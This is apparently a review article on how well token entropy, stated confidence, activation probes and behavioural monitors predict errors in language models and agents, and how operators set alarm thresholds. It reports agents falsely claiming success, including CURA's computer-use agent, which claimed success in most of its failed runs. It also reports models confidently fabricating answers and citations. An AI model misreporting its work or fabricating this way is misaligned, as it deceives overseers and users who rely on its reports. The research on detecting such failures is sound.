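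| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.650 | 0.009 |

On HotpotQA, stated confidence and the step-number baseline did not differ significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions, stated confidence ranked runs significantly better than the step number, whose AUROC was 0.495, but was much worse calibrated. On ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents had up to 50 turns, the step number did better on every measure. Successful runs tended to finish early, and failing ones tended to run towards the limit. Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence tended to be higher in runs that failed.

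A count of turns can't provide an early warning, however, and on ALFWorld the errors came early. Among runs with at least one error, the first came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama-3.1-8B. The agents' confidence in the action they took at that point averaged about 0.85. In around 60% of these runs, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the error, but no more than 10% of them succeeded. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agents used up their remaining turns recovering from the error.

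### A theorem about unfinished runs

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Holistic Trajectory Calibration, their classifier for finished runs, could also give early warnings. They support this with a theorem that the lowest prediction error achievable from the classifier's features never rises as a run gets longer.

The theorem doesn't show that early prediction works, because it would hold even if the features contained no information until the final turn, which is close to what Li and colleagues found. The proof also assumes that the features at each turn preserve all the information in earlier features. A monitor that stores all past values meets this assumption, but the 48 features include averages and last-turn values, from which earlier values can't always be recovered. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their current version needs complete runs and that they haven't fully developed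 the early-warning version.

### Training agents to predict their own outcome

Better evidence for early prediction comes from training the agent to estimate its own chance of success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, to train Qwen2.5-7B to state at every turn the probability that its current run would succeed. When a run ended, each stated probability earned a reward of 1 minus its squared error (the Brier score is the average of these squared errors), so the agent gained nothing by exaggerating.

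Hathidara first trained a model on recorded runs from ALFWorld, TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The table gives AUROC over all turns, with entropy's sign flipped so that low entropy counts as confidence. The last column gives the AUROC for predictions based only on turn number and output length, measured on the trained model's outputs.

| Tasks | Stated: before | Stated: after | Entropy: before | Entropy: after | Turn number and length |
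|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.741 | 0.660 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.667 | 0.399 | 0.855 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.806 | 0.430 | 0.799 |

Before training, entropy predicted the outcome better than stated confidence in all three environments. It kept most of that advantage after Hathidara statistically removed the effects of turn number and length. After training, mean entropy was about a sixth of its earlier level, and on TextWorld and WebShop it was lower on turns from failing runs. Fine-tuning an agent can therefore make a previously useful entropy signal unreliable.

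Turn number and length alone still predict failure better than the trained confidence does on ALFWorld and TextWorld. To separate the confidence score's predictive power from that of the turn count, Hathidara also trained the agent on live ALFWorld runs, with six attempts at each task, and measured AUROC over the first three turns. The last column covers four versions of the reward.

| What the AUROC compares | Before | After |
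|---|---|---|
| Any successful run with any failed run | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Tasks, by their average confidence | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Successful and failed attempts at the same task | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Turn number only, any runs | 0.499 | 0.499–0.500 |

Even at the first turn, before the agent had received any feedback, AUROC over all runs rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. The turn number can't explain the improvement over all runs, because it is useless as a predictor this early. The agent mostly learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. It doesn't seem to have become better at telling a good attempt from a bad one, since no version improved significantly when Hathidara compared attempts at the same task. Those comparisons used only 7 to 13 tasks, so they could have missed a modest gain.

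Among the 10% of early turns with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful runs after training, compared with 49% before. This is enough for an operator to decide which tasks to hand to a person before the agent has done much, but it wouldn't help them decide whether to restart an attempt, because a new attempt faces the same task.

Expected calibration error (ECE) over all turns fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. A constant estimate would achieve most of this improvement. Only 5.7% of turns belonged to successful runs, because failed runs were longer, so estimating a 0.057 probability of success at every turn would give a Brier score of 0.054.

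On live TextWorld games, training appeared to improve comparisons between attempts at the same task by 0.07 over the first three turns. However, AUROC rose only from 0.476 to 0.506, and a version trained just to write its confidence in the right format reached 0.517. This is weak evidence that confidence early in a run predicts the outcome of an individual attempt.

### How much depends on the task

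Li and colleagues suspected that early prediction would be easier where actions have lasting effects. An agent loses only time when it abandons a search, but if it runs a command that changes files, it can limit what it can do later. They tested this on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence for the three models they ran on both kinds of task.

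| Model | Research, halfway | TerminalBench, halfway | Research, end | TerminalBench, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The type of task clearly matters, since the same models did 0.07 to 0.20 better at the halfway point on TerminalBench. Path switching is a less certain explanation. It was detected in fewer runs on TerminalBench (50%) than on BrowseComp (87%), but it was rarer still on Humanity's Last Exam.

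Some of the TerminalBench result may reflect how hard each task looked from the start. For Qwen3.5-122B, AUROC was already 0.76 a fifth of the way through the run and rose only to 0.78 by halfway. That would happen if the early signals reflected the task's difficulty and the later ones added little about the attempt itself. Comparing attempts at the same task, as Hathidara did, would test this.

Stated confidence isn't always a useful signal on tasks where actions have lasting effects, either. Actions on ALFWorld change the simulated household, yet the AUROC of stated confidence over all turns was 0.29 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.53 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.74 for Hathidara's untrained Qwen2.5-7B. The type of task can't explain such a wide spread on a single benchmark, though the prompts and settings also differed between the two studies.

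*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) predicted later failures from the first tool result, using features such as how many words it shared with the question. The test mixed clean tool results with corrupted ones, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise corruption. Recognising corruption is useful if an operator's tools are unreliable, but the test provides little evidence about predicting mistakes the agent makes with good data.

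*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a system by Wang and colleagues that predicts failure from unfinished software engineering runs and restarts the unpromising ones. The system reduced token use by 14.6% to 20.4% at a false-positive rate of 5%. Its training included pairs of successful and failed runs on the same task, which should help it judge the attempt and not just the task's difficulty.

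## Errors made with low entropy, and what the model's internal states add

Entropy and other token-probability scores cannot flag a false statement to which the model assigns high probability. How much this matters to an operator depends on how common such errors are and whether the model's internal states contain information about errors that its output probabilities lack.

### How common confident errors are

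In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pairs of open models 22,267 trivia questions. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further to follow instructions. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities (the inverse of perplexity) was at least 0.95. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's reported counts.

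| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Wrong among confident answers, base | Wrong among confident answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.4% | 6.1% | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.2% | 7.9% | 3% | 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 2.7% | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.3% | 2.5% | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.5% | 9.3% | 4% | 23% |

If an operator had accepted every answer from a tuned model that scored above 0.95, between one in ten and one in four of those answers would have been wrong. In one of these errors, a model attributed John le Carré's *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold* to Ian Fleming. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 493 as false, so faulty answer keys don't explain the result.

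The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. For Qwen3-8B, confident errors rise from 50 to 1,768 in one set of results and from 92 to 924 in another. The paper also gives conflicting figures on whether instruction tuning raised or lowered accuracy.

Entropy was almost useless for catching confident errors. In a test with LLaMA-3-8B, an entropy threshold that kept 97% of the correct answers removed only 4.8% of the confident errors, while discarding 3% of answers at random would have removed about 3%. This is nearly inevitable because confident errors are defined by their high token probabilities, and an answer with such high probabilities can't have much entropy.

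Having several agents discuss a question doesn't eliminate the problem. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 11.8% at the lowest confidence level to 6.4% at the highest. Hallucination was most pronounced at intermediate entropy, where partial agreement can reinforce an unsupported claim.

### Fabrications and learned misconceptions

Models make some confident errors by answering questions that have no answer. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. If the study doesn't exist, the model should say so, but it may instead write a fluent summary of invented findings, with low entropy throughout.

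In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) gave three models 500 unanswerable questions. Llama-3-8B confidently fabricated an answer 93% of the time, GPT-4o 91% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 88%. Chauhan computed 15 confidence scores based on token probabilities, agreement across samples or assessments by judge models. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 had an AUROC below 0.5, and no weighted combination exceeded 0.61 for any model.

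P(True) had the lowest result, at 0.33 for GPT-4o, although it had reached 0.68 on ordinary trivia. Part of this reversal may arise because P(True) depends on whether the model would label its reply "True". When the reply is "I don't know", it is unclear what that label would mean, so honest refusals could get low scores for a reason unrelated to confidence.

A model can also learn a falsehood from its training data. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a system that searches for information only when entropy is high. A popular but incorrect quotation produced low entropy, so the system skipped the search that might have corrected it.

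Resampling the answer often fails to expose confident errors. When Huang and colleagues resampled such errors at temperature 0.7, 68% persisted for Mistral-7B and 72% for Qwen3-8B. At temperature 1.0, fewer than half persisted, but agreement across samples still had an AUROC of only about 0.55 for Mistral-7B and 0.53 for Qwen3-8B.

A persistent error can come from a default answer as well as from a memorised falsehood. Chauhan suggests that models asked for an obscure person's occupation sometimes settle on a common answer, such as "politician", and repeat it confidently. A second model might catch either kind of error, unless it has learned the same falsehood or default.

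*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model sometimes gives a wrong answer with confidence even though it can produce the right one. To measure how often this happens, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, took questions that a model answered correctly every time when asked directly, put them in prompts with equivalent meaning, and collected the wrong answers. Depending on the model and the setting, 9% to 43% of these errors had high certainty. Rewording the question could expose some of them even when resampling the same prompt does not.

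### Citations and refusals

Mason and Anand found that four instruction-tuned models wrote invented citations with lower entropy than real ones. Their explanation is that a model can easily produce text in the format of "Smith et al., 2024", while a real citation requires specific details that the model may have only partly memorized. A monitor that flags high entropy would then flag the real citations and miss the invented ones.

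The discussion of this reversal includes no separate AUROC for citations, so the reversal's strength is unclear. A related experiment with 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, offers indirect evidence. The system checked the outputs with the highest entropy. When it checked 30% of outputs, adding a lookup of whether cited sources exist raised accuracy from 90.2% to 91.8%. When it checked 10%, the lookup lowered accuracy slightly, from 81.7% to 81.1%. Citations were a minority of the questions, which limits how much the lookup could help. For an operator whose system writes many references, the lookup is the better test regardless of entropy, because it checks directly whether each source exists.

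A model that has learned to say "I don't know" can write an honest refusal with as little entropy as a well-known fact. This does no harm when the question has no answer, because the refusal is correct. But a monitor that treats low entropy as a sign of a completed task will also accept refusals when the model should have answered. Mason and Anand don't measure how often this happens. In Chauhan's test, at most 7% to 12% of replies could have been refusals, so fabrication was by far the more common failure with those models.

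Refusals also change which errors remain. Suppose a model makes 30 errors in 100 answers, 20 with high entropy and 10 with low entropy. If it is then trained to refuse in 18 of the 20 high-entropy cases, 12 errors remain, 10 of them with low entropy. The model is now more reliable, but an entropy monitor can catch at most 2 of the 12 errors, down from 20 of the original 30. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) makes the general point that as language models abstain more often, most of their remaining errors are confident ones.

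### Right answers with high entropy

The opposite mistake, flagging a correct answer, is common when the answer can be phrased in many good ways. Suppose a model gives a name with a probability of 0.98. As a one-word answer, the name passes a threshold of 0.95. In a six-token sentence, the name and three other tokens might each have a probability of 0.98, while the remaining two, which could easily have been different words, have 0.75. The geometric mean is then 0.90 and the answer fails, even though the probability of the name hasn't changed.

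Huang and colleagues compared a trained version of Mistral-7B, which tended to answer in sentences of about 10 to 12 tokens, with the base model, whose answers were about three tokens long. Only 0.4% of the trained model's answers reached the 0.95 confidence threshold, compared with 14% of the base model's. When the threshold was lowered to 0.80, the trained model made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341). Its entropy at the first token was also 37% lower, so the small share of answers above 0.95 was weak evidence that training had made the model less confident.

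Even when the prompt asked for just a name, between 30% and 55% of the tuned models' correct answers scored below 0.95. Wording can't explain all of these low scores, since a model can also be unsure of an answer it gets right. A stricter threshold would catch more errors but also flag more correct answers.

### What training does to the signal

Models guess confidently partly because of how researchers grade them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty. If a right answer earns one point and any other response, including "I don't know", earns none, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average.

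Huang and colleagues also followed one family of models, based on LLaMA-3.1-8B, through successive stages of training. The answers stayed about three tokens long, so length can't explain the changes.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong among confident answers | First-token entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% | 3.63 |
| Imitating example answers | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% | 2.82 |
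| Learning from preferred answers | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% | 2.15 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% | 1.94 |

A fixed threshold of 0.95 accepts about four times as many answers from the final model as from the base model. Raising the threshold would remove some of the extra errors. The table shows that a probability of 0.95 means something different after each stage, but it doesn't show that the probabilities become any worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

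The third stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(β × Δ)

Here σ is the function that turns any number into a probability, β is a positive constant, and Δ is the increase in the preferred answer's log-probability during training minus the increase in the rejected answer's. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so training keeps pushing the model to be more confident, even about facts it never learned. Huang and colleagues cap Δ, and set the cap lower where the original model was uncertain. Compared with ordinary DPO, this reduced confident errors by 35% after eight passes through the training data but only 2.4% after one, so the cap matters mainly in long training runs.

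The prompt format also has a large effect on the number of confident errors. When the researchers removed the markup that separates the user's message from the model's reply, LLaMA-3-8B's confident errors dropped from 637 to 108, compared with 18 for the base model. Without the markup, about 15% of the increase over the base model remained for LLaMA-3-8B, 34% for Qwen3-8B and 51% for Mistral-7B. The researchers attribute most of the increase to the changed weights, but these counts don't support that for LLaMA-3-8B or Qwen3-8B. An operator who changes the prompt format should therefore test the signal again, even if the model is the same.

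Studies disagree about which training stage makes models overconfident. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Xie and colleagues in which training models to imitate example answers preserved calibration, while reinforcement learning and DPO caused overconfidence. But in the table above, confident errors had already quadrupled after the imitation stage. The two results concern different probabilities, since Xie and colleagues used the probability of "Yes" when a model judged its own answer.

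Sharma and Chopra (2025) report in *Think Just Enough* that training can also make entropy a better signal of errors. They measured the mean token entropy of three models with advanced reasoning training on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Wrong answers had clearly higher entropy in all nine combinations of model and test. The means differed by 0.66 to 1.95 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.68 to 0.92 if the values are normally distributed. For Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, the difference was 0.19 standard deviations and not statistically significant.

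Sharma and Chopra conclude that informative entropy emerges from advanced post-training and is absent from standard instruction-tuned models. The contrast is smaller than it looks because they tested Llama only on the science questions, where the reasoning models' entropy differences correspond to an AUROC of about 0.70, against 0.55 for Llama. The highest values come from sets of only 30 mathematics problems. Llama is also the only standard instruction-tuned model in the comparison, so its size or family could explain the difference instead of its training.

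Other results contradict the general claim. Across the four instruction-tuned models that Mason and Anand ran themselves, entropy had an AUROC of 0.76. However, their test mixed answerable and unanswerable questions, which may be easier to tell apart than right and wrong answers to similar questions. Log-probabilities also had an AUROC of 0.76 on trivia for Gemma 3 27B, the instruction-tuned model in Kumaran and colleagues' study.

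GPT-OSS-20B, one of the reasoning models, is the model whose certainty Zhou and colleagues found hardly better than guessing for comparing responses to the same question.

### Reading the model's activations

A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes as it processes text, including the hidden states of its layers. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, that takes the thousands of numbers in one hidden state as input. Researchers train the probe on answers labelled right or wrong to look for information about errors. This requires access to the model's internals, so an operator can't do it through an interface that returns only text.

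A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned something simpler, such as which topics the model is bad at. According to Kumaran and colleagues, earlier probes by Azaria and Mitchell separated true statements from false ones with 60% to 80% accuracy.

Huang and colleagues looked for warning signs by computing which token each layer of Mistral-7B would have predicted if it had been the last layer. When the model answered confidently, the leading token pulled ahead only in about the last 15% of layers, and this pattern was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. They conclude that there is no early warning inside the model. However, their method shows only how strongly each layer favours particular tokens, so it could miss information about errors in some other form.

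### Predicting an error and predicting the model's verdict

Kumaran and colleagues found such information in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions, got 75.5% right and stated its confidence in each answer. It then saw each question again with its own answer and had to judge whether the answer was correct by replying "Y" or "N". Finally, it gave a second answer.

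The researchers trained probes on the activations at the line break directly after the answer. A language model processes text in order, so these activations can depend on the question and answer but not on the later instruction to verify the answer. The table gives the AUROC of the probe and of a combination of other signals, such as log-probability and stated confidence.

| What the score predicts | Other signals | Probe |
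|---|---|---|
| Whether Gemma says "Y" or "N", all answers | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Whether Gemma says "Y" or "N", wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether a new answer is right, after a wrong first answer | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The 0.986 is easy to misread as near-perfect error detection. It measures how well the probe predicts what Gemma will *say* about its answer, and Gemma is often wrong about that. It said "Y" to 98% of its right answers but also to 68% of its wrong ones. In every 100 answers, "N" would flag about 8 of the 24 or 25 errors, along with one or two correct answers. As a score for correctness, this verdict has an AUROC of 0.65, well below the 0.76 of log-probability. (The comparison is slightly unfair to the verdict, which has only two values and so produces many ties.)

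A probe that reproduced the verdict perfectly would therefore miss two-thirds of the errors. The probes weren't trained to predict whether the first answer was correct, so the study doesn't establish how well these activations would detect errors directly.

The model's internal states contain information that log-probabilities lack. Among Gemma's wrong answers, log-probability was no better than chance at predicting which ones the model would admit were wrong (an AUROC of 0.48), while stated confidence reached 0.74. The probe's score also had a correlation of only 0.21 with log-probability. This small overlap makes the probe's score a good candidate for combining with log-probability, if it also tracks whether answers are correct.

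Only the last row of the table concerns a fact about the world. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, and nothing in its outputs predicted which replacements would be right. The probe predicted this weakly, on 856 cases. When the researchers replaced Gemma's answers with wrong ones written by another model, the probe's AUROC for successful corrections rose to between 0.81 and 0.86. Gemma rejected these answers far more often than its own, so the second test included many questions it could easily answer correctly.

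A further experiment tested whether Gemma uses the information. The researchers overwrote the answer's tokens with average values, which destroyed Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original activations only at the line break, in one middle layer, recovered about 74% of that ability. Erasing only those activations in an otherwise normal run had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

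### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

If activations contain information about errors, training might teach a model to report it. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition When Trained to Predict Their Own Accuracy*, tried this with ten open models. Each model was given a multiple-choice question on science, medicine or arithmetic and, before answering, predicted the probability it would give to the correct option. Training adjusted a probe at the end of the network and a small set of additional weights.

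The training appeared to work very well. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics that weren't in the training data.

But accuracy usually rises with how concentrated a model's answers are, so a model could do well at predicting accuracy by predicting concentration instead. The researchers measured concentration by applying the formula for top-K confidence to the answer options. The result is 1 when one option has all the probability and 0 when all are equally likely.

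If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, the concentration is 0.88 whichever option it favours. The model's accuracy, in the study's sense, is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't, so a confident error has high concentration but low accuracy.

In medicine, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was far too high on many questions where the model reliably picked a wrong option. It also never fell below 25%, the success rate of random guessing, though the model's accuracy on many questions was lower. In arithmetic, the same procedure produced confidence that correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with concentration (0.84).

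Similarity to the training questions seems to explain the difference. The arithmetic test questions were close to the ones in training, while the medical test covered new specialities. When models trained on arithmetic answered science or medical questions, their confidence tracked concentration too. Across individual questions, the further a question was from the training data, the closer the confidence was to concentration.

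Yax and colleagues conclude that a model learns to assess how settled its own answer is, which works on any topic, and learns from experience which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, which doesn't carry over to new kinds. If they are right, this kind of training adds little to what entropy already shows on unfamiliar questions, and confident errors there may be undetectable from the model's internal states.

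This is compatible with the Gemma study because the two studies tested models at different points. The ten models had to predict their accuracy before they answered, while Gemma's activations were recorded after a complete answer, when the model could compare it with the question. Similarly, a person may fail to recall a name but recognise that a suggested one is wrong. The ten models were also smaller than Gemma and chose from fixed options without reasoning first. Still, Gemma accepted most of its wrong answers even when it had the complete answer to check.

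An operator most needs to know whether a probe trained to detect errors on familiar questions also detects confident errors on new kinds of questions. Chauhan came closest to testing this, with probes trained on Llama-3-8B's right and wrong answers to trivia. The probe on the final layer had an AUROC of 0.72 on other trivia questions but only 0.43 on the unanswerable questions. On the unanswerable questions, the probes on layers 8 and 24 reached 0.63 and 0.61, while the one on layer 16 was at chance (0.47). After correction for testing four layers, only the layer 8 result was distinguishable from chance, and only barely. That result also depends on just 36 replies out of 500 that counted as correct, so it justifies a larger test but is not yet a signal to rely on.

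## Setting a threshold and acting on the score

An operator has to decide which scores trigger a response and what that response is. Both decisions depend on how the score behaves on the operator's own tasks, so the first step is to label outputs from those tasks.

### Labels from the actual setting

*Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in production at the bank Capital One. The system uses about 8,500 internal documents to answer questions from customer-support staff, and withholds any answer whose confidence score is too low. The staff rate answers with a thumbs up or down, and experts then check a sample of each. The expert check matters because a fluent wrong answer can easily get a thumbs up.

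The score comes from a small network trained on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers report that it outperformed several other ways of estimating confidence. In their tests, when the system withheld 29.9% of all answers, 95% of the answers it displayed were correct.

Withholding answers also means withholding correct ones. If 85% of all the answers were right, then out of 1,000 the system would display 701, about 35 of them wrong, and withhold 299, of which about 115 would be wrong and about 184, more than 60%, would be right.

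A threshold also biases the labels collected after it takes effect, because staff can't rate answers they never see. An operator who wants to recalibrate later should also send reviewers a random share of the withheld outputs.

### Three ways to recalibrate

Recalibration replaces each score s with an estimate of the success rate at that score. Two common methods work on the log-odds of the score, L = log(s / (1 − s)).

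- *Temperature scaling* divides L by a constant T and converts the result back to a probability.
- *Logistic recalibration*, or Platt scaling, replaces L with aL + b, so it can also shift all the scores up or down together.
- *Isotonic regression* fits the non-decreasing step function that is closest to the outcomes. It merges neighbouring scores whose success rates are in the wrong order.

In this invented example, each score occurs equally often.

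| Original score | Success rate | Temperature scaling, T = 2 | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.575 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.575 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but it also fits noise more easily, so it needs more labels. The operator should hold out some labelled outputs to check the fit.

None of these methods can fix a poor ranking. Temperature scaling and logistic recalibration with a positive a keep the outputs in the same order, so AUROC stays the same. Isotonic regression can change the order only by creating ties.

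*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of error that recalibration cannot remove. A model scores every answer 0.9 but is right 80% of the time. In the other 20%, it always confuses minutes with hours. Lowering every score to 0.8 makes calibration perfect and reduces the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 comes from errors that are entirely predictable from the kind of question, but no function of the score can remove it, because right and wrong answers have the same score.

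Recalibration can't add threshold values either. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) tested nine models on three two-way classification tasks and counted the distinct confidence levels at which an operator could set a threshold. The models' stated confidence gave between 1 and 13 levels. GPT-4o-mini had two on one task, so an operator who wanted to automate the most confident 70% of cases would probably have found no threshold that did so.

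A score built from ten sub-questions had 228 levels on the same task and ranked cases about as well, but it takes ten calls to the model. For GPT-4.1-mini, a score built the same way ranked cases much worse than stated confidence on two of the three tasks. Where log-probabilities are available, getting finer levels from the recalibrated probability of "yes" takes less compute.

If a score is well calibrated, the threshold is a rough lower limit on the accuracy of the outputs the system accepts. For example, if it accepts everything above 0.8, at least about 80% of those outputs should be right. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that the minimum token probability, recalibrated with a local form of Platt scaling, was useful for deciding which code revisions to suppress, while coarser methods were inadequate.

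### A threshold from the costs

Suppose a wrong refund costs $50 and a review costs $5. Accepting a refund that has a probability s of being right has an expected cost of (1 − s) × $50, which is less than $5 when s is above 0.9. More generally, if a review costs a fraction c of what an undetected error costs, Dey and colleagues accept an output when

score ≥ 1 − c

This rule assumes calibrated scores and reviewers who catch every error. If reviewers miss 20% of errors, a review is worth less, and the threshold for the refunds drops to 0.875.

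Small changes in score near the threshold can have large effects. In one test on mathematics problems with c = 0.1, recalibration lowered the highest score of a Qwen model from 0.900015 to 0.899516, and the share of answers accepted automatically fell from 73% to zero.

An operator with enough labels can avoid this problem without recalibrating, by choosing the threshold that would have given the lowest loss on past outputs. In 23 of 24 settings, Dey and colleagues got a lower average review loss by fitting thresholds directly to the original scores than by fitting them to the recalibrated scores. Recalibration is more useful if the loss assigned to each outcome changes often, since the operator can then recalculate the threshold without fitting it again.

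### How many alarms are real

Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones. For 1,000 outputs, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Correct | 95 | 855 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms (about 30%) are real, because correct outputs far outnumber wrong ones. The detector is still informative, since the error rate is 1.2% among the outputs it doesn't flag, compared with 5% among all outputs. If it flagged only 1% of correct outputs and still caught 80% of the wrong ones, 81% of its alarms would be real.

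Whether 30% is good enough depends on the costs. With the refund figures above, 135 reviews cost $675 and prevent $2,000 of losses. If a wrong refund cost only $10, the reviews would prevent $400 of losses, which is less than they cost. Reviewers may also become less careful when seven out of ten alarms are false.

### Checking every turn

False alarms accumulate when a monitor checks every turn. If each turn of a faultless run has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 20 turns is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. At 1% per turn, the chance falls to 18%, and keeping it to 10% would require a rate of about 0.5% per turn.

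Real turns aren't independent and runs differ in length, so an operator can't rely on this calculation to set a threshold. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) calibrates on whole runs instead, recording the highest risk score each past successful run reached. A run triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score passes the threshold, so a threshold above 90% of these maxima would flag about 10% of similar successful runs, regardless of how their turns depend on each other.

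To allow for chance in the sample, the method sets the threshold somewhat higher. With 100 successful runs, a false-alarm limit of 10% and 95% confidence, it uses the 96th-lowest maximum instead of the 90th. The number of successful runs n has to satisfy

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − limit)

This gives 29 runs for a limit of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. With fewer runs, the method never raises an alarm.

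The guarantee holds for any risk score, but a better score catches more failures. Sadhuka and colleagues' risk score is the odds of failure given the scores so far, divided by the odds before the run. If 80% of runs succeed, the starting odds of failure are 0.25. If a classifier estimates a 40% chance of success after the sixth turn, the odds of failure are 1.5 and the risk score is 6. On one of six datasets, stopping runs at the alarm kept up to 90% of the agent's original accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

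### CURA's limit on false alarms

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar guarantee to computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Its agent, built on the model Qwen3.7-Plus, solved 290 of 361 tasks in the OSWorld benchmark. The agent claimed success in 64 of its 71 failures and never declared that it had failed.

CURA doesn't use token probabilities. At each step it combines six signals:

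- phrases such as "different approach" in the agent's recent reasoning
- how unusual the step's duration, length and effect on the screen are, compared with successful runs
- how far the next screen differs from a prediction
- the number of tokens written
- how the agent's visits are spread over different screens
- how new the current screen is

It puts the signals on a common scale, adds them up, and accumulates the result:

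risk = max(0, previous risk + step score − 0.5)

Step scores of 0.2, 1.5, 2.0 and 0.1 give risks of 0, 1.0, 2.5 and 2.1. The risk added by a single odd step soon fades, but the risk from a series of them accumulates until it triggers an alarm.

Kumar and colleagues use some of the successful runs to model normal behaviour and others to set the threshold. They start with a very high threshold and lower it until a statistical test can no longer rule out a false-alarm rate above the chosen limit, then keep the last threshold that passed. This gives 95% confidence that the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm is within the limit.

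This guarantee holds if future successful runs resemble the calibration runs, so it applies to the same agent on similar tasks. It doesn't set a minimum share of failures that CURA will catch. The table compares CURA with alarms based only on the number of tokens or steps.

| False-alarm limit | CURA's false alarms | Failures caught: CURA | Failures caught: tokens | Failures caught: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
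| 5% | 1.9% | 24% | 27% | 18% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 41% | 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 14.0% | 56% | 38% | 47% |

CURA's figures are averages over 200 random splits, with false alarms measured on successful runs not used for calibration. The simpler alarms had a slight advantage because they were tested on the same runs used to set their thresholds. For finished runs, CURA's full score had an AUROC of 0.828 and the token count alone had 0.802, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

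At the 10% limit, about 64% of CURA's alarms would be real on these tasks, where a fifth of runs failed. If 5% of runs failed and the detection rates stayed the same, 28% would be real. CURA also depends on the system visibly struggling. It caught 61% of failures in tasks that used several applications, 22% in browser tasks, and none of the five in document and media-player tasks. The failed runs it missed typically ended quickly with a confident claim of success.

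The researchers could test log-probabilities more fully on a smaller open agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The best log-probability score separated false claims of completion from true ones with an AUROC of 0.687, lower than that of several behavioural signals that need no access to the model. Because this was the best of several scores, it may overstate how well log-probabilities work. For the main agent, log-probabilities contained no information about failure beyond the length of the run.

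The behavioural signals need refitting for each agent. On the smaller agent, the combined score did worse than run length and token count alone (0.768 versus 0.784).

### Abstain, ask, retry or escalate

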